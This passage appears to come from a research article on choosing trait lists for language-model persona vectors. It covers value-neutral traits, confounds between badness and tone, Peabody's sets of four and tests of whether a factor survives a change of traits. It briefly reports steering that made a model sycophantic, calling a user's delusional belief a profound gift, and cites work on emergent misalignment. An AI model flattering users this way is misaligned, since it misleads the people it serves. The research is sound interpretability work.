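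Raters can also disagree about a trait whose average is near zero. "Guarded" and "controlled" had almost the same average for social desirability, −0.10 and −0.06, but the ratings for "controlled" were more spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.83 compared with 1.05 for "guarded". Many people evidently think that being controlled is clearly good or clearly bad. Such a word is a poor choice for a neutral trait, because a model could have learned either view.

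People may also rate a trait word at the midpoint because they don't know what it means. In *The Valence of Self-Generated (Status Updates) and Other-Generated (Wall-Posts) Information*, a study of impressions on Facebook, 70 students rated 557 trait words for likeability and another 32 rated how well they knew the meanings. Britz and colleagues let people say that they didn't know a word, and included ten invented words to identify those who weren't paying attention.

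Showing that a trait is neutral takes far more raters than showing that it is bad. Suppose that different people rate the two poles and that the ratings of each pole have a standard deviation of 1.3, close to what Britz and colleagues found for "introverted". With 50 raters for each pole, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±0.5. With 200, it is about ±0.25. With three untrained raters, it would be about ±2, so they could recognise cruelty as bad but could not show that formality is neutral.

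### Matching items on desirability

Okada and colleagues used their ratings to build a questionnaire that makes it hard to give the flattering answer. Each item pairs two statements that are about equally desirable, and the model rates which is more accurate on a scale from 1 (left much more accurate) to 7 (right much more accurate), so it can't simply agree with every good statement and reject every bad one, as it can on an ordinary questionnaire.

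The researchers began with 98 statements about the Big Five and considered only pairs whose statements measure different traits. An optimisation program chose 30 pairs, using each statement at most once. It first minimised the largest desirability gap within any pair, then reduced the remaining gaps. Each of the five traits had to appear 12 times, and each combination of two traits three times. The largest gap in the final set was 0.18 points and the average was 0.03. For example, "Am the life of the party" (rated 6.47 for desirability) is paired with "Enjoy wild flights of fantasy" (6.45).

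The matching worked fairly well. Okada and colleagues told nine models, each playing 50 invented people, to answer either honestly or in a way that would make a good impression. With ordinary ratings, the second instruction significantly shifted scores in the flattering direction for all 45 combinations of model and trait. With matched pairs, it significantly shifted scores for only four, though the answers reflected the invented personalities somewhat less accurately.

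Matched items aren't necessarily neutral. Only four of the 60 statements in the final questionnaire have ratings between 4 and 6, and several pairs consist of two virtues or two serious faults. To make a neutral trait, a researcher should match the two poles of one trait in the same way. "Thorough" and "concise" may both be desirable, but if people rate them equally, the difference between them is neutral.

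A reasonable rule is that a trait's two poles should differ by no more than 0.5 on each of three scales, for pleasantness, desirability and moral worth, that run from −3 to 3. The cut-off is a judgement call, so the researcher should choose it before seeing any vectors.

### What makes a neutral trait useful

Verbosity, formality, humour, technicality and concreteness are good candidates, but careless wording can make any of them sound like a virtue or a vice. Researchers are used to writing prompts for faults, which are meant to contrast good behaviour with bad. In the sycophancy prompts that Moskvoretskii and colleagues used, one character has an "almost pathological compulsion" to please people and the other prides himself on intellectual honesty. Writing prompts for a neutral trait in the same way makes one end of it sound worse than the other. Zeng and colleagues describe "loquacious"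 replies as ones that may over-explain or wander, and the opposite as concise and economical. A fairer contrast would be between replies that give background and examples and replies that give only the main point.

Okada and colleagues' ratings show how easily the other traits can make one pole look better. "Have a rich vocabulary" scored 7.80, so a technical pole could look like the clever one. "Am not interested in abstract ideas" scored 3.17, which would make concreteness look like a limitation. Both statements describe what a person has or lacks, and it is safer to describe what the reply does, such as whether it uses specialist terms or everyday words and whether it explains through cases or principles.

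Humour needs a narrower definition. *LikeBench* (2025), a test of how likeable chatbots are, distinguishes several styles, including humour that keeps a conversation friendly, humour used to cope, jokes about oneself and jokes at other people's expense. A prompt that asks only for humour may produce some mockery, which would add a little unkindness to the vector. The prompt should ask for playful remarks that don't make fun of anyone, and the opposite trait should be earnestness rather than dullness.

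Even well-worded poles can become unequal if the questions favour one. For example, a question about a letter to a judge makes casual language look like a mistake. Geng and colleagues had a model write their scenarios and told it to avoid any in which one response would be easier, fit a familiar social role better or be what most people would do.

Neutral traits must also describe a real difference in behaviour. The public quiz that Geng and colleagues used included a Coke–Pepsi scale, and few people would call either pole immoral. But the way the model's vector for this scale related to other traits barely matched the pattern in people's ratings, with a correlation of 0.10. Adding scales like this would lower the good-versus-bad factor's share without making any other factor easier to find.

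The model must act out the neutral traits as strongly as the others. If the two sides of a trait barely differ, its vector will be short or noisy. An unscaled vector of half the usual length contributes a quarter as much to the total variation. Scaling every vector to the same length evens out the contributions, but it also enlarges the noise in the short vectors.

In the earlier example, style had a larger share than evaluation, 22.0% to 17.2%. If random noise made up half the squared length of each style vector, the style loadings would fall from 0.6 to about 0.42, and style's share would drop to 14.1%. Evaluation would then come first only because the researcher had elicited the style traits badly.

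Published filters vary in strictness. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) extracted formality and humour alongside toxicity and sycophancy. They kept responses that scored above 50 for one side and below 50 for the other, so scores of 51 and 49 could both pass. Lu and colleagues required a difference of at least 50 points between the two prompts. Geng and colleagues required at least ten clear responses for each pole. They found that traits with a wider gap in scores tended to match human ratings better (correlation 0.31).

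Whichever filter the researcher uses, they should publish each trait's average gap and compare the gaps for neutral traits with those for good and bad ones. This check should use the text of the replies, because the vectors alone can be misleading. Bas and Novak found almost no relation between how far apart the two sets of examples were and how well steering worked (a correlation of −0.045).

There must also be enough neutral traits for a rival factor to form. In the simple model from earlier, $k$ neutral traits with loadings of $s$ on a shared factor overtake $n$ good and bad traits with evaluative loadings of $e$ when

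$$(k-1)\,s^2 > (n-1)\,e^2$$

If the loadings are equal, the factor shared by more traits explains more of the variance. Five unrelated neutral traits don't share a factor, so the researcher should choose neutral traits in families that could plausibly share one.

### Traits that are neutral to people but not to the assistant

Developers may have rewarded a chatbot for being brief or cautious. For that model, "concise" and "cautious" could be part of the same trained character as "honest" and "helpful", even if people rate being concise or cautious as neither better nor worse than the opposite.

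Plisiecki and colleagues' questionnaires may provide another example. Items about feelings and inner experience tended towards one end of the main component, while socially desirable items tended towards the other. The researchers tentatively suggest that companies train models both to be agreeable and to avoid presenting themselves as human. Talking about feelings isn't a fault in a person, but an assistant may have learned to avoid it much as it learned to avoid faults.

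The way to find out is to measure where the model stands by default. *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a positive, a negative and a neutral prompt for each Big Five trait to place a model on a scale from 0 to 100. A simple version of the idea is

$$\text{position} = 100 \times \frac{(h_0 - h_A)\cdot(h_B - h_A)}{\lVert h_B - h_A \rVert^2}$$

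where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the average activations for the two poles and $h_0$ is the average under a neutral prompt. A position of 0 means that the model's default is level with pole A, 100 means that it is level with pole B, and 50 is halfway.

Zeng and colleagues offer a shortcut that uses only the model's replies. They ask 20 to 40 questions without steering the model, and count a trait as a default if the replies average at least 70 out of 100 for it. It gave the same classification as their full procedure for 92.5% of traits in one model and 88.5% in the other. Guessing a model's traits is less reliable. In Karny and colleagues' study, people who had just designed a chatbot misjudged how strongly it would show 11 of 15 traits.

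Human judgements of traits can match a model's defaults so closely that a list of traits can't separate the two. A psychologist who had not seen the steering results labelled seven of Zeng and colleagues' clinician traits desirable and ten undesirable. Both models showed six of the seven desirable traits by default and none of the undesirable ones. If a factor separated the desirable traits from the undesirable ones, nobody could tell whether it tracked good clinical conduct or similarity to the model's default behaviour. The only trait that could help is an exploratory stance, which the psychologist considered desirable in moderation and neither model showed by default. The labels are one expert's opinion, but asking more experts probably wouldn't remove the overlap.

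Language models can help rate the traits. Ratings from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the two models Okada and colleagues used, each correlated at 0.95 with Britz and colleagues' human averages for 100 adjectives. Most of that agreement comes from telling clearly good words from clearly bad ones. Because the human averages vary so widely, a correlation of 0.95 still leaves a typical error of about half a point on the scale from −3 to 3, which is as large as the margin allowed for a neutral trait. Models are therefore useful for sorting a long list of candidates, but people should rate the ones that seem neutral.

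When people's and models' ratings disagree, the human ratings should take precedence, because the claim is about what people consider good. A model's ratings also measure only its answers about a trait, which may differ from its behavior. Neither kind of rating can replace measuring the default.

If people rate a trait as neutral but the model's default lies close to one pole, the researcher should keep the trait but put it in a separate group. Reversing its keying won't help, because the default stays just as close to the same pole. These traits can help separate goodness from resemblance to the Assistant. If "concise" and "cautious" load alongside the virtues, the factor probably reflects the Assistant's trained character at least in part. The main neutral group should contain traits whose default is near the middle, perhaps between 35 and 65.

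### Turning eight bad traits into a list of 24

Suppose a researcher starts with the traits cruel, dishonest, greedy, arrogant, vengeful, reckless, lazy and sycophantic. Adding kind, honest and generous would contribute little, because they only reverse traits already on the list. The four desirable traits added below were therefore chosen because they are new to the list and good in different ways. The other 12 additions are neutral, so the full list has 12 evaluative traits and 12 neutral ones.

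The ratings are invented to show the format. Each is the first pole's average minus the second's, with both poles rated from −3 to 3.

| Added trait | Pleasant | Desirable | Moral | Reason for adding it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair / biased | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | A virtue that isn't the opposite of any of the eight |
| Cheerful / gloomy | 4.5 | 3.0 | 0.3 | Pleasant without being moral |
| Resourceful / easily stuck | 2.5 | 3.5 | 0.2 | Competent without being moral |
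| Brave / timid | 2.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 | Admirable, but only partly moral |
| Gives background / gets to the point | −0.2 | −0.3 | 0.0 | Verbosity, with no rambling |
| Formal / casual | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.0 | Register, with politeness kept equal |
| Specialist terms / everyday words | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | Technicality, with accuracy kept equal |
| Explains through cases / through principles | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | Concreteness, described as a method |
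| Playful / earnest | 0.5 | −0.2 | −0.1 | Humour without a target |
| Figurative / literal | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | A sixth trait for the style family |
| Recommends one course / lays out options | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | Directness, without pressure |
| Proven methods / new methods | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 | Openness, without calling either side dull or rash |
| Starts with the whole / starts with the details | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.0 | Order of work, with quality kept equal |
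| Works alone / checks in often | 0.0 | −0.2 | −0.1 | Independence, with permission for both |
| Risks first / opportunities first | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Caution, which training may have rewarded |
| Speaks personally / stays impersonal | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.0 | Self-disclosure, which training may have discouraged |

The last two traits are only provisionally in the neutral group. If the model's default is close to "risks first" or "stays impersonal", the researcher should move that trait to the separate group and find a replacement.

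The list has eight traits keyed to their bad pole and four keyed to their good pole. Reversing two of those eight, for example by replacing "dishonest" with "honest", would make it six of each, so centring would remove little of the evaluative factor. For the neutral traits, a coin toss can decide which pole counts as positive.

Using equal numbers of evaluative and neutral traits can still favour the evaluative factor. The neutral traits come in two families, six about style and six about how to approach a task, which may be unrelated. If they are, and all the loadings are 0.5, evaluation would account for 15.6% of the variance and each neutral family for 9.4%, only because 12 traits share one factor and six share each of the others. The researcher could correct for this by also analysing six of the evaluative traits, chosen in advance, with the two neutral families. The evaluative traits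 might also split up, since Geng and colleagues found competence and warmth on separate components, and this list includes both "resourceful" and "cruel".

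## Including undesirable traits that differ in tone

Including neutral traits allows other factors to emerge, but it can't show what the good-versus-bad factor consists of. Cruelty, contempt and vengefulness are bad, and a model acting them out also writes harshly. If every bad trait on a list is harsh and every good trait is gentle, a factor for harshness will separate the good traits from the bad ones just as a factor for badness would, however many neutral traits the list contains.

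In at least one published list, the undesirable traits mostly share a harsh tone. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) uses eight traits in four opposing pairs: evil and nurturing, callous and supportive, hostile and patient, arrogant and diplomatic. Steering towards the bad traits made replies more hostile, and steering towards the good ones made them more emotionally attuned. The paper concludes that the directions encode dispositions rather than surface style. The effects were too orderly to be noise, but hostility and attunement are close to tone, so measuring them can't distinguish a disposition to harm people from a habit of speaking harshly.

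### Pleasant vices and harsh virtues

The remedy is to add bad traits with a pleasant tone and good traits with a harsh one. A moral factor and a tone factor then predict different loadings. In this table, a plus sign means bad for the moral factor and harsh for the tone factor:

| Kind of trait | Examples | Moral factor | Tone factor | Equal mixture of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad and harsh | Cruelty, contempt | + | + | + |
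| Bad and pleasant | Flattery, charming manipulation, cheerful recklessness | + | − | Near zero |
| Good and harsh | Blunt honesty, sternness | − | + | Near zero |
| Good and pleasant | Kindness, patience | − | − | − |

Cruelty and kindness fit every column of the table, so only traits like flattery and blunt honesty, whose desirability and tone differ, can show which column is right. The last column shows that a loading near zero doesn't necessarily mean a trait is neutral. Flattery could have one because its badness and pleasantness cancel out.

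Tone is a serious alternative explanation for a good-versus-bad factor, because pleasantness is the leading component of the emotion vectors in the open models discussed earlier. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found the same in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and also found that a more pleasant tone doesn't always mean better conduct. Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. In one test, a user believed that their paintings predicted the future. With the "loving" vector added, the model gave a warmer but clearly worse reply, calling this a profound gift. With the vector subtracted, it rejected the belief more bluntly than it normally would.

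The eight bad traits from the earlier example need little change. The cruel, arrogant, vengeful and greedy characters can stay harsh. The sycophantic character is already pleasant, and the prompts can make the dishonest one charming, the reckless one cheerful and the lazy one easy-going.

The choice of a trait's opposite matters as much as the choice of the trait. Contrasting flattery with tactful honesty mostly removes the difference in tone, because both are pleasant. The list of traits needs contrasts like the one between flattery and blunt honesty, where the undesirable trait is pleasant and the desirable one is harsh. Sternness can be studied the same way, by contrasting a supervisor who curtly refuses to approve an unsafe building site with a genial one who approves it.

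Raters should score the tone of sample replies on a separate scale. Telling them to ignore the conduct may not be enough, since people who disapprove of a reply may also call it unpleasant. Hiding the user's message helps. "What a brilliant plan" sounds equally warm whether the plan is good or hopeless, and a rater who can't see the plan can't tell whether the reply is flattery.

### When two factors look like one

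The earlier algebraic model needs only one more shared direction. Let $b_i$ be a trait's loading on badness and $t_i$ its loading on tone, positive for harsh and negative for pleasant. If the two directions are at right angles and the rest of each vector is unique to its trait, then

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) = b_i b_j + t_i t_j$$

Suppose eight harsh vices each have loadings of 0.4 on badness and 0.4 on tone. Any two have a cosine of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32, so without centring the first component accounts for (1 + 7 × 0.32)/8, or 40.5%, of the total. No other component accounts for more than 8.5%, so badness and tone together look like one strong factor.

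Now make four of the vices pleasant, so that their tone loadings become −0.4. Two vices with the same tone still have a cosine of 0.32, but for a harsh vice and a pleasant one the two terms cancel and the cosine is zero. For $n$ vices, half of them harsh and half pleasant, the shares are

$$\text{badness} = \frac{1+(n-1)b^2-t^2}{n}, \qquad \text{tone} = \frac{1+(n-1)t^2-b^2}{n}$$

where $b$ and $t$ are the sizes of the loadings. Here both come to 24.5%. The single factor was two equal ones all along.

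| Loading on badness | Loading on tone | Eight harsh vices: single factor | Four harsh, four pleasant: badness | Four harsh, four pleasant: tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 40.5% | 24.5% | 24.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 42.3% | 33.3% | 17.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 42.3% | 17.3% | 33.3% |

With loadings of 0.5 on badness and 0.3 on tone, badness is still the first component on the mixed list, explaining 33% of the variance compared with 17% for tone. Swapping the loadings puts tone first by the same margin. On the list of harsh vices, the first component explains 42.3% of the variance in both cases.

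When two components explain equal shares of the variance, any pair of perpendicular directions in the same plane explains it equally well. The software might return one component for badness and another for tone, or one for the harsh vices and another for the pleasant ones. If the first two shares are close, the researcher should examine the whole plane before naming either axis.

Replacing four harsh vices with four gentle virtues doesn't help separate badness from tone, because both loadings change sign. The single factor stays at 40.5%, as in the model with one shared direction. Virtues become informative when some of them are harsh. They are also necessary if the researcher plans to centre the vectors, because centring a list of four harsh and four pleasant vices removes badness and leaves tone as the only factor. With two traits of each of the four kinds, the two factors still have uncentred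 shares of 24.5% each, and centring preserves both.

### Peabody's sets of four

Pettersson and Turkheimer's sets of four adjectives follow a method that Dean Peabody introduced in 1967. One of Peabody's sets describes people who hold on to money as "thrifty" or "stingy", and people who spend it freely as "generous" or "extravagant". "Thrifty" and "generous" are both approving, so comparing them isolates the difference in the behavior described, while comparing "thrifty" with "stingy" isolates the difference in approval.

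Saucier, Ostendorf and Peabody (2001), in *The Non-Evaluative Circumplex of Personality Adjectives*, contrast Peabody's deliberate choice of non-neutral words with two other ways to control for evaluation. One is to use only fairly neutral words, and the other is to statistically remove each word's desirability rating from the data. For trait vectors, Peabody's method has the advantage of keeping evaluation in the data, so the researcher can compare its size with that of other factors.

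When Peabody controlled for evaluation in this way, two descriptive dimensions appeared repeatedly. One ran from tight to loose, with thrifty and stingy people at the tight end, and the other from assertive to unassertive. Peabody later reviewed the evidence in *Evaluative and descriptive aspects in personality perception* (1970) and concluded that description and evaluation matter about equally in determining which traits go together, although many psychologists had assumed that evaluation dominates.

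To use the method for trait vectors, a researcher can put tone in the place of description. Take a salesperson whose customer asks about an extended warranty that they don't need:

| | Advises against it | Sells it anyway |
|---|---|---|
| **Pleasant** | Warmly explains that the customer can save the money | Charms the customer into buying |
| **Harsh** | Curtly tells the customer not to waste the money | Bullies the customer into buying |

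The model answers the same questions as each of the four characters. If $h$ is the average activation for each one, then

$$\text{badness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h_{\text{charming}} - h_{\text{warm}}) + (h_{\text{bullying}} - h_{\text{curt}})\right]$$

$$\text{tone} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(h_{\text{bullying}} - h_{\text{charming}}) + (h_{\text{curt}} - h_{\text{warm}})\right]$$

The usual method would compare only the bully with the warm adviser, and that difference equals the badness vector plus the tone vector. The charmer minus the curt adviser equals badness minus tone. After building several such sets, say for a teacher, a doctor and a colleague, the researcher can check whether the badness vectors are similar across sets. If they aren't, but the tone vectors are, then the original traits formed a single factor because of tone.

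Only some of the traits need four characters each. *Social Desirability Bias*, an online textbook chapter, describes a questionnaire method that uses sets of four to identify a desirability factor and then estimates how strongly that factor affects ordinary items. Similarly, a researcher could use a few sets of characters to find the badness and tone directions, then measure how strongly each of the other traits loads on them.

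Even when tone is controlled for, "bad" might not mean immoral. In *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, Peabody and Goldberg (1989) had four judges rate how similar 114 trait words were in meaning to the poles of 57 scales. They could rotate the three largest factors into general evaluation and Peabody's two descriptive dimensions. But honest–dishonest, moral–immoral and fair–unfair also formed a small separate factor. It explained 7% of the variance for the two judges who drew the finest distinctions and 3% for the other two, though a factor based on only three scales could hardly have been large. When people rated themselves or their peers on the same scales, these three grouped with agreeableness and conscientiousness instead of forming their own factor.

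### Moral, grammatical and economic good

In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) directly tested whether language models distinguish between different kinds of good. They started with 17 sentences about actions ranging from donating a kidney to selling counterfeit cancer medication. They wrote four versions of each, with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, giving 68 sentences in which morality and grammar varied independently. A second set of 68 sentences, all grammatically correct, instead varied the price of an irrelevant object across four levels. In the kidney sentence, for example, the nurse wears a watch that costs between $25 and $7,500.

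People distinguished morality from grammar. About 41 people rated each sentence for each quality, and the average ratings for the two qualities correlated at only 0.05. The correlation was much higher in several open models: 0.46 in Qwen 2.5 7B, 0.40 in Gemma 3 27B and 0.33 in Gemma 2 9B. On a scale from −10 to 10, Qwen gave a grammar score of −3.77 to "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", although the sentence has no errors.

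Morality influenced Qwen's grammar ratings, but not the other way around. Qwen's moral ratings correlated at 0.97 with people's moral ratings and at 0.05 with their grammar ratings. Its grammar ratings correlated at 0.74 with people's grammar ratings, but also at 0.43 with their moral ratings. Rarity doesn't seem to explain this, even though ungrammatical sentences and descriptions of atrocities are both unusual. When Cho and colleagues matched the versions on how predictable they were to the model, its two sets of ratings still correlated at 0.40.

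The results for price look even stronger, but they are less convincing than those for grammar. Qwen's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with morality and at only 0.24 with actual price. Some smaller closed models also showed the effect, including GPT-5.4 nano at 0.46, while large closed models mostly didn't mix up the different kinds of value. However, the models had to rate the economic value of a whole sentence, and saving a life could reasonably count as worth more than a watch. There is also no human baseline, because the researchers used retail prices instead of asking people.

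Cho and colleagues then built a morality vector from the open models' activations by subtracting the average for 48 harmful acts from the average for 48 virtuous ones. They built vectors for grammar and price similarly. In Qwen, the sentences' positions along the morality and grammar vectors correlated at 0.75 in the layer with the highest correlation, which overstates the typical overlap. Morality and price correlated at 0.37 in an early layer but at −0.80 in a middle one. If a single direction represented everything good, the correlation would not reverse between layers. A researcher who looked at only one layer could conclude either that such a direction exists or that it doesn't.

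Interfering with the morality vector improved the other ratings. In Qwen, the correlation between economic ratings and price rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, and the grammar ratings moved closer to people's. The intervention reversed the moral part of the activations because removing it had not worked reliably. The improvement is good evidence that moral content affected the other judgements, but it doesn't show that removing the vector would fix them. Versions of the models without chatbot training had similar overlaps in their activations. Cho and colleagues suspect the overlap comes from the many meanings of "good" in ordinary text.

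The study shows that a trait vector built from one kind of good can also respond to another. A "competent" vector might line up with kindness partly because it also responds to moral content. The influence was one-way, since the morality vector's readings barely changed with grammar or price, and this gives some support to calling that vector moral. But the virtuous sentences also described more pleasant events than the harmful ones, so the vector may partly track pleasantness. Pleasant vices and harsh virtues would test for this, whereas the control tests the study used, on animal size, temperature and wet weather, would not.

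### Traits that don't fit the design

The main practical difficulty is finding traits that combine bad conduct and pleasant tone in equal measure. Peabody's 1967 study faced a similar problem and left out words for achievement and friendliness, because it was too hard to separate what they describe from the approval they express. English has many compliments for both bold and cautious people, for example, but few for unfriendly ones. The 1984 follow-up, *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences*, added the achievement and friendliness words.

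Flattery is also less bad than cruelty, and this difference in severity alone can make the loadings ambiguous. Suppose four harsh vices have loadings of 0.5 on badness and 0.4 on tone, while four pleasant vices have 0.3 and −0.4. The first component then explains 27.9% of the variance, with loadings of 0.74 for the harsh vices and −0.06 for the pleasant ones. The pleasant vices' loadings are too close to zero to show whether the component is a moral factor, which should give them clear positive loadings, or a tone factor, which should give them clear negative ones.

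In that case it is better to use the ratings themselves. If $m_i$ is how bad people rate trait $i$ and $r_i$ is how harsh they rate its replies, both measured from the neutral point, the researcher can fit

$$\cos(v_i, v_j) \approx \beta\, m_i m_j + \tau\, r_i r_j$$

to all the pairs of traits and compare $\beta$ with $\tau$. The traits no longer have to be equally bad or equally pleasant. They only have to vary enough that badness and harshness don't rise and fall together.

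The model may also change a trait's tone while acting it out. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 18 model versions play 800 fictional characters and used a language model to score how well each portrayal matched the character. The average score fell from 3.21 for moral heroes to 2.62 for villains. Models often replaced subtle scheming with open aggression. In one scene between two manipulative rulers, Claude Opus 4.1 wrote a shouting match with insults and physical threats, while GLM-4.6 kept the rulers' calculated smiles.

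Yi and colleagues attribute the problem to safety training, which may discourage deception more than rudeness. Their scores for individual traits support this only weakly. Deceitful villains lost more points than cruel ones (3.54 against 3.33), but loyal villains lost more than either (3.74). Whatever the cause, a model that writes villains shouting instead of manipulating is a problem for anyone extracting a vector for charming manipulation, because the replies would be bad and harsh, like those for the other undesirable traits.

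Even a partial change of tone can make the misleading good-versus-bad factor reappear. In the tied example, suppose the four pleasant vices turn out to be neutral in tone, with loadings of zero instead of −0.4. The tie at 24.5% becomes a lead of 30.0% to 13.0%, and all eight vices load positively on the first component. A researcher who checked only the trait names would think the test had confirmed a badness factor.

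Some traits are hard to elicit or strengthen. *PERSONA* reports that steering toward "self-interested" had little effect even at high strength, while "dependable" was already so strong that the model could show little more of it. After gpt-oss-20b refused to act out "evil", Zeng and colleagues had to use a nonstandard method to recover that direction. If the traits lost this way are the undesirable ones with a pleasant tone, the undesirable traits that remain will again be harsh in tone, even if no one intended that.

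The judge model should therefore score each reply for tone as well as for the trait, and the researcher should discard sarcastic flattery and manipulation that takes the form of threats. The published results should list the average tone scores next to the traits. If too few replies remain for one undesirable trait with a pleasant tone, another may be easier to elicit. For example, a model may be more willing to play a cheerful guide who dismisses a storm warning than a con artist, because the guide doesn't have to deceive anyone.

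## Testing whether the factor survives a change of traits

Suppose a researcher has extracted vectors for a mixed list of 24 traits, half of them value-neutral, and the first component separates the good traits from the bad ones. The result could still depend on those particular traits. To find out, the researcher has to change the list and check whether the same direction appears again.

### Recognising the same direction

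Comparing variance shares can't show whether the factor survives a change of traits, because two components of the same size can point in unrelated directions. For example, the first component from one of Schramowski and colleagues' random verb lists was about as large as those from the other lists but had nothing to do with approval. A share also depends on the total variance it is measured against. In 18,777 ordinary chat responses, the components that Lu and colleagues found among their role vectors explained only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations.

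*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* recomputed its six moral directions from an independent set of 30 vignettes. In both sets, the directions had a positive average cosine with one another, a strong leading component and about five effective dimensions. But the new version of each direction matched the old one only weakly, with cosines of 0.07 to 0.21. Some of this mismatch is noise, since each new direction came from just five vignettes. The paper also notes that random directions would fill about five dimensions too, so the agreement on that measure means little.

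Within one model, the most direct measure is the cosine between the two components. Its sign doesn't matter, because a component has no natural positive end. Random directions have cosines close to zero, so almost any real effect beats chance. Noise in the trait vectors also keeps the cosine below 1. Geng and colleagues computed vectors for the same trait from different pairs of fictional characters, and the median similarity between two versions was 0.60. The similarity between one version and the average of the other four was 0.75. A researcher can find the practical maximum by extracting vectors for the whole list of traits twice, with different prompts, and comparing the resulting components.

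Cosines between single components can mislead when the first two components explain similar shares of the variance. Suppose the first two components are competence and then warmth for one list of traits, and "competent and warm" and then "competent but cold" for another. The two first components have a cosine of 0.71, even though both pairs span the same plane.

Principal angles solve this problem. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one plane and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions at right angles to that first pair. In the example both are zero. If the columns of $A$ and $B$ hold the first $k$ components from each list, scaled to length 1, the cosines of the angles are the singular values of $A^\top B$. Averaging their squares gives a single score between 0 and 1:

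$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, used this kind of score. Nadaf gave a Qwen model identical responses after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as carefully cautious, and repeated this in four subject areas, computing a four-dimensional subspace for each. The subspaces overlapped by 0.51 on average, 657 times the value for random subspaces. But subspaces for writing style overlapped even more, at 0.80, so scores hundreds of times the random baseline are evidently easy to get. Comparing the two kinds of subspace with each other is more useful, and the core shared by the reckless–cautious contrasts overlapped the shared style core by only 0.18.

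Neither measure works between models, because their activations have different coordinates. If two studies used the same traits, a researcher can compare the loadings instead. Tucker's congruence coefficient is the cosine between two lists of loadings, $x$ and $y$:

$$\varphi = \frac{\sum_i x_i y_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i x_i^2 \,\sum_i y_i^2}}$$

By convention, a congruence of 0.85 or more is a good match, and 0.95 or more means the factors are the same. These cut-offs are partly subjective. *semanticfa* (2026), a paper about software for analysing questionnaires, reports that personality researchers saw a bigger difference between factors with low congruence than intelligence researchers did.

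A list of vices can also produce a high coefficient automatically. Loadings of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in one model and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 in another have a congruence of 0.95, even though the traits rank in the opposite order. The coefficient is more informative when the list has traits at both ends of the factor and in the middle.

### Five ways to change the list

The easiest test is to drop one trait at a time. This can expose a factor that depends on a single odd trait, but passing the test is weak evidence that the factor would survive a larger change of traits. In the earlier model of eight vices with evaluative loadings of 0.5, the component from seven of them has a cosine of 0.98 with the component from all eight.

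Dropping "cruel" changes little if its near-synonym "sadistic" stays, so it is better to drop whole clusters of similar traits. Geng and colleagues grouped scales whose human ratings correlated at 0.8 or more, positively or negatively, and left out all comparisons within a group. The match between the model's trait similarities and people's fell only from 0.76 to 0.71.

The worst result matters more than the average one. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) refitted its five factors 17 times, leaving out some of the language models each time. The worst-matching factor had a congruence of 0.98 in the median refit, but it fell below 0.90 in four refits.

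A more demanding test is to drop all the good traits, or all the bad ones. If good and bad are opposite ends of one direction, the component from the bad traits alone should match the component from the good traits alone. If the two components are unrelated, the bad traits share one thing and the good traits another, and the factor on the full list was only a contrast between two groups. The researcher should skip centring in this test, since it could remove the factor. Even if the components match, the factor could reflect tone or similarity to the model's default.

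With a large pool of traits, the researcher can draw hundreds of random lists, each with the same numbers of good, bad and neutral traits, and count how often evaluation is the first factor. Keeping the mix constant isolates the effect of the particular words. The researcher can then change the mix in steps to find how many neutral traits it takes before evaluation is no longer first. Random draws can't correct for a pool that is itself slanted, as it is in research on the dark factor of personality.

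Two lists with no traits in common are a stricter test than two lists that overlap. In the model with one shared direction, the components from two separate lists of $n$ traits, each with a loading of $e$, should have a cosine of

$$\frac{n e^2}{1+(n-1)e^2}$$

The cosine between the two components is below 1 even when both lists measure the same factor, because each component partly reflects what is unique to its own traits. With loadings of $e = 0.5$, the expected cosine is 0.57 for lists of four traits, 0.73 for eight and 0.89 for 24. In this model $e^2$ is the average cosine between traits keyed to the same pole, so the researcher can estimate the expected value from the lists. A cosine far below that value suggests that the lists have different leading factors.

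If the same factor appears in two lists of harsh vices, it could still reflect harshness rather than badness, so one list should contain harsh vices and the other pleasant ones. The lists should also use different questions and neutral baselines. Subtracting the same baseline from every trait adds the same error to every vector, which makes the vectors look more alike. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* suggests varying the model's persona as well, because detectors based on trait vectors may work less well when the model adopts a persona other than the default assistant.

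Finally, the researcher can fix the component, have people rate some new traits, predict where each trait will fall, and only then extract the traits' vectors. The traits must be new because a trait that helped to form a component always loads more strongly on it. In the eight-vice model, the original vices load at 0.59, while an equally bad ninth vice would load at 0.43. The predictions should include neutral traits, which ought to fall near zero, and pleasant vices, for which conduct and tone predict opposite signs. If moral ratings predict the loadings better than tone and similarity to the default do, the researcher has a case for calling the component moral.

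However, a factor that predicts new traits well isn't necessarily large. It could put every new trait in the right order and still explain only 5% of the variance. Removing the leading component from every vector shows how much structure remains. When Geng and colleagues did this, the match between the model's trait similarities and people's fell from 0.76 to 0.61, so most of the agreement didn't depend on that component.

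### Seven safety traits in four models

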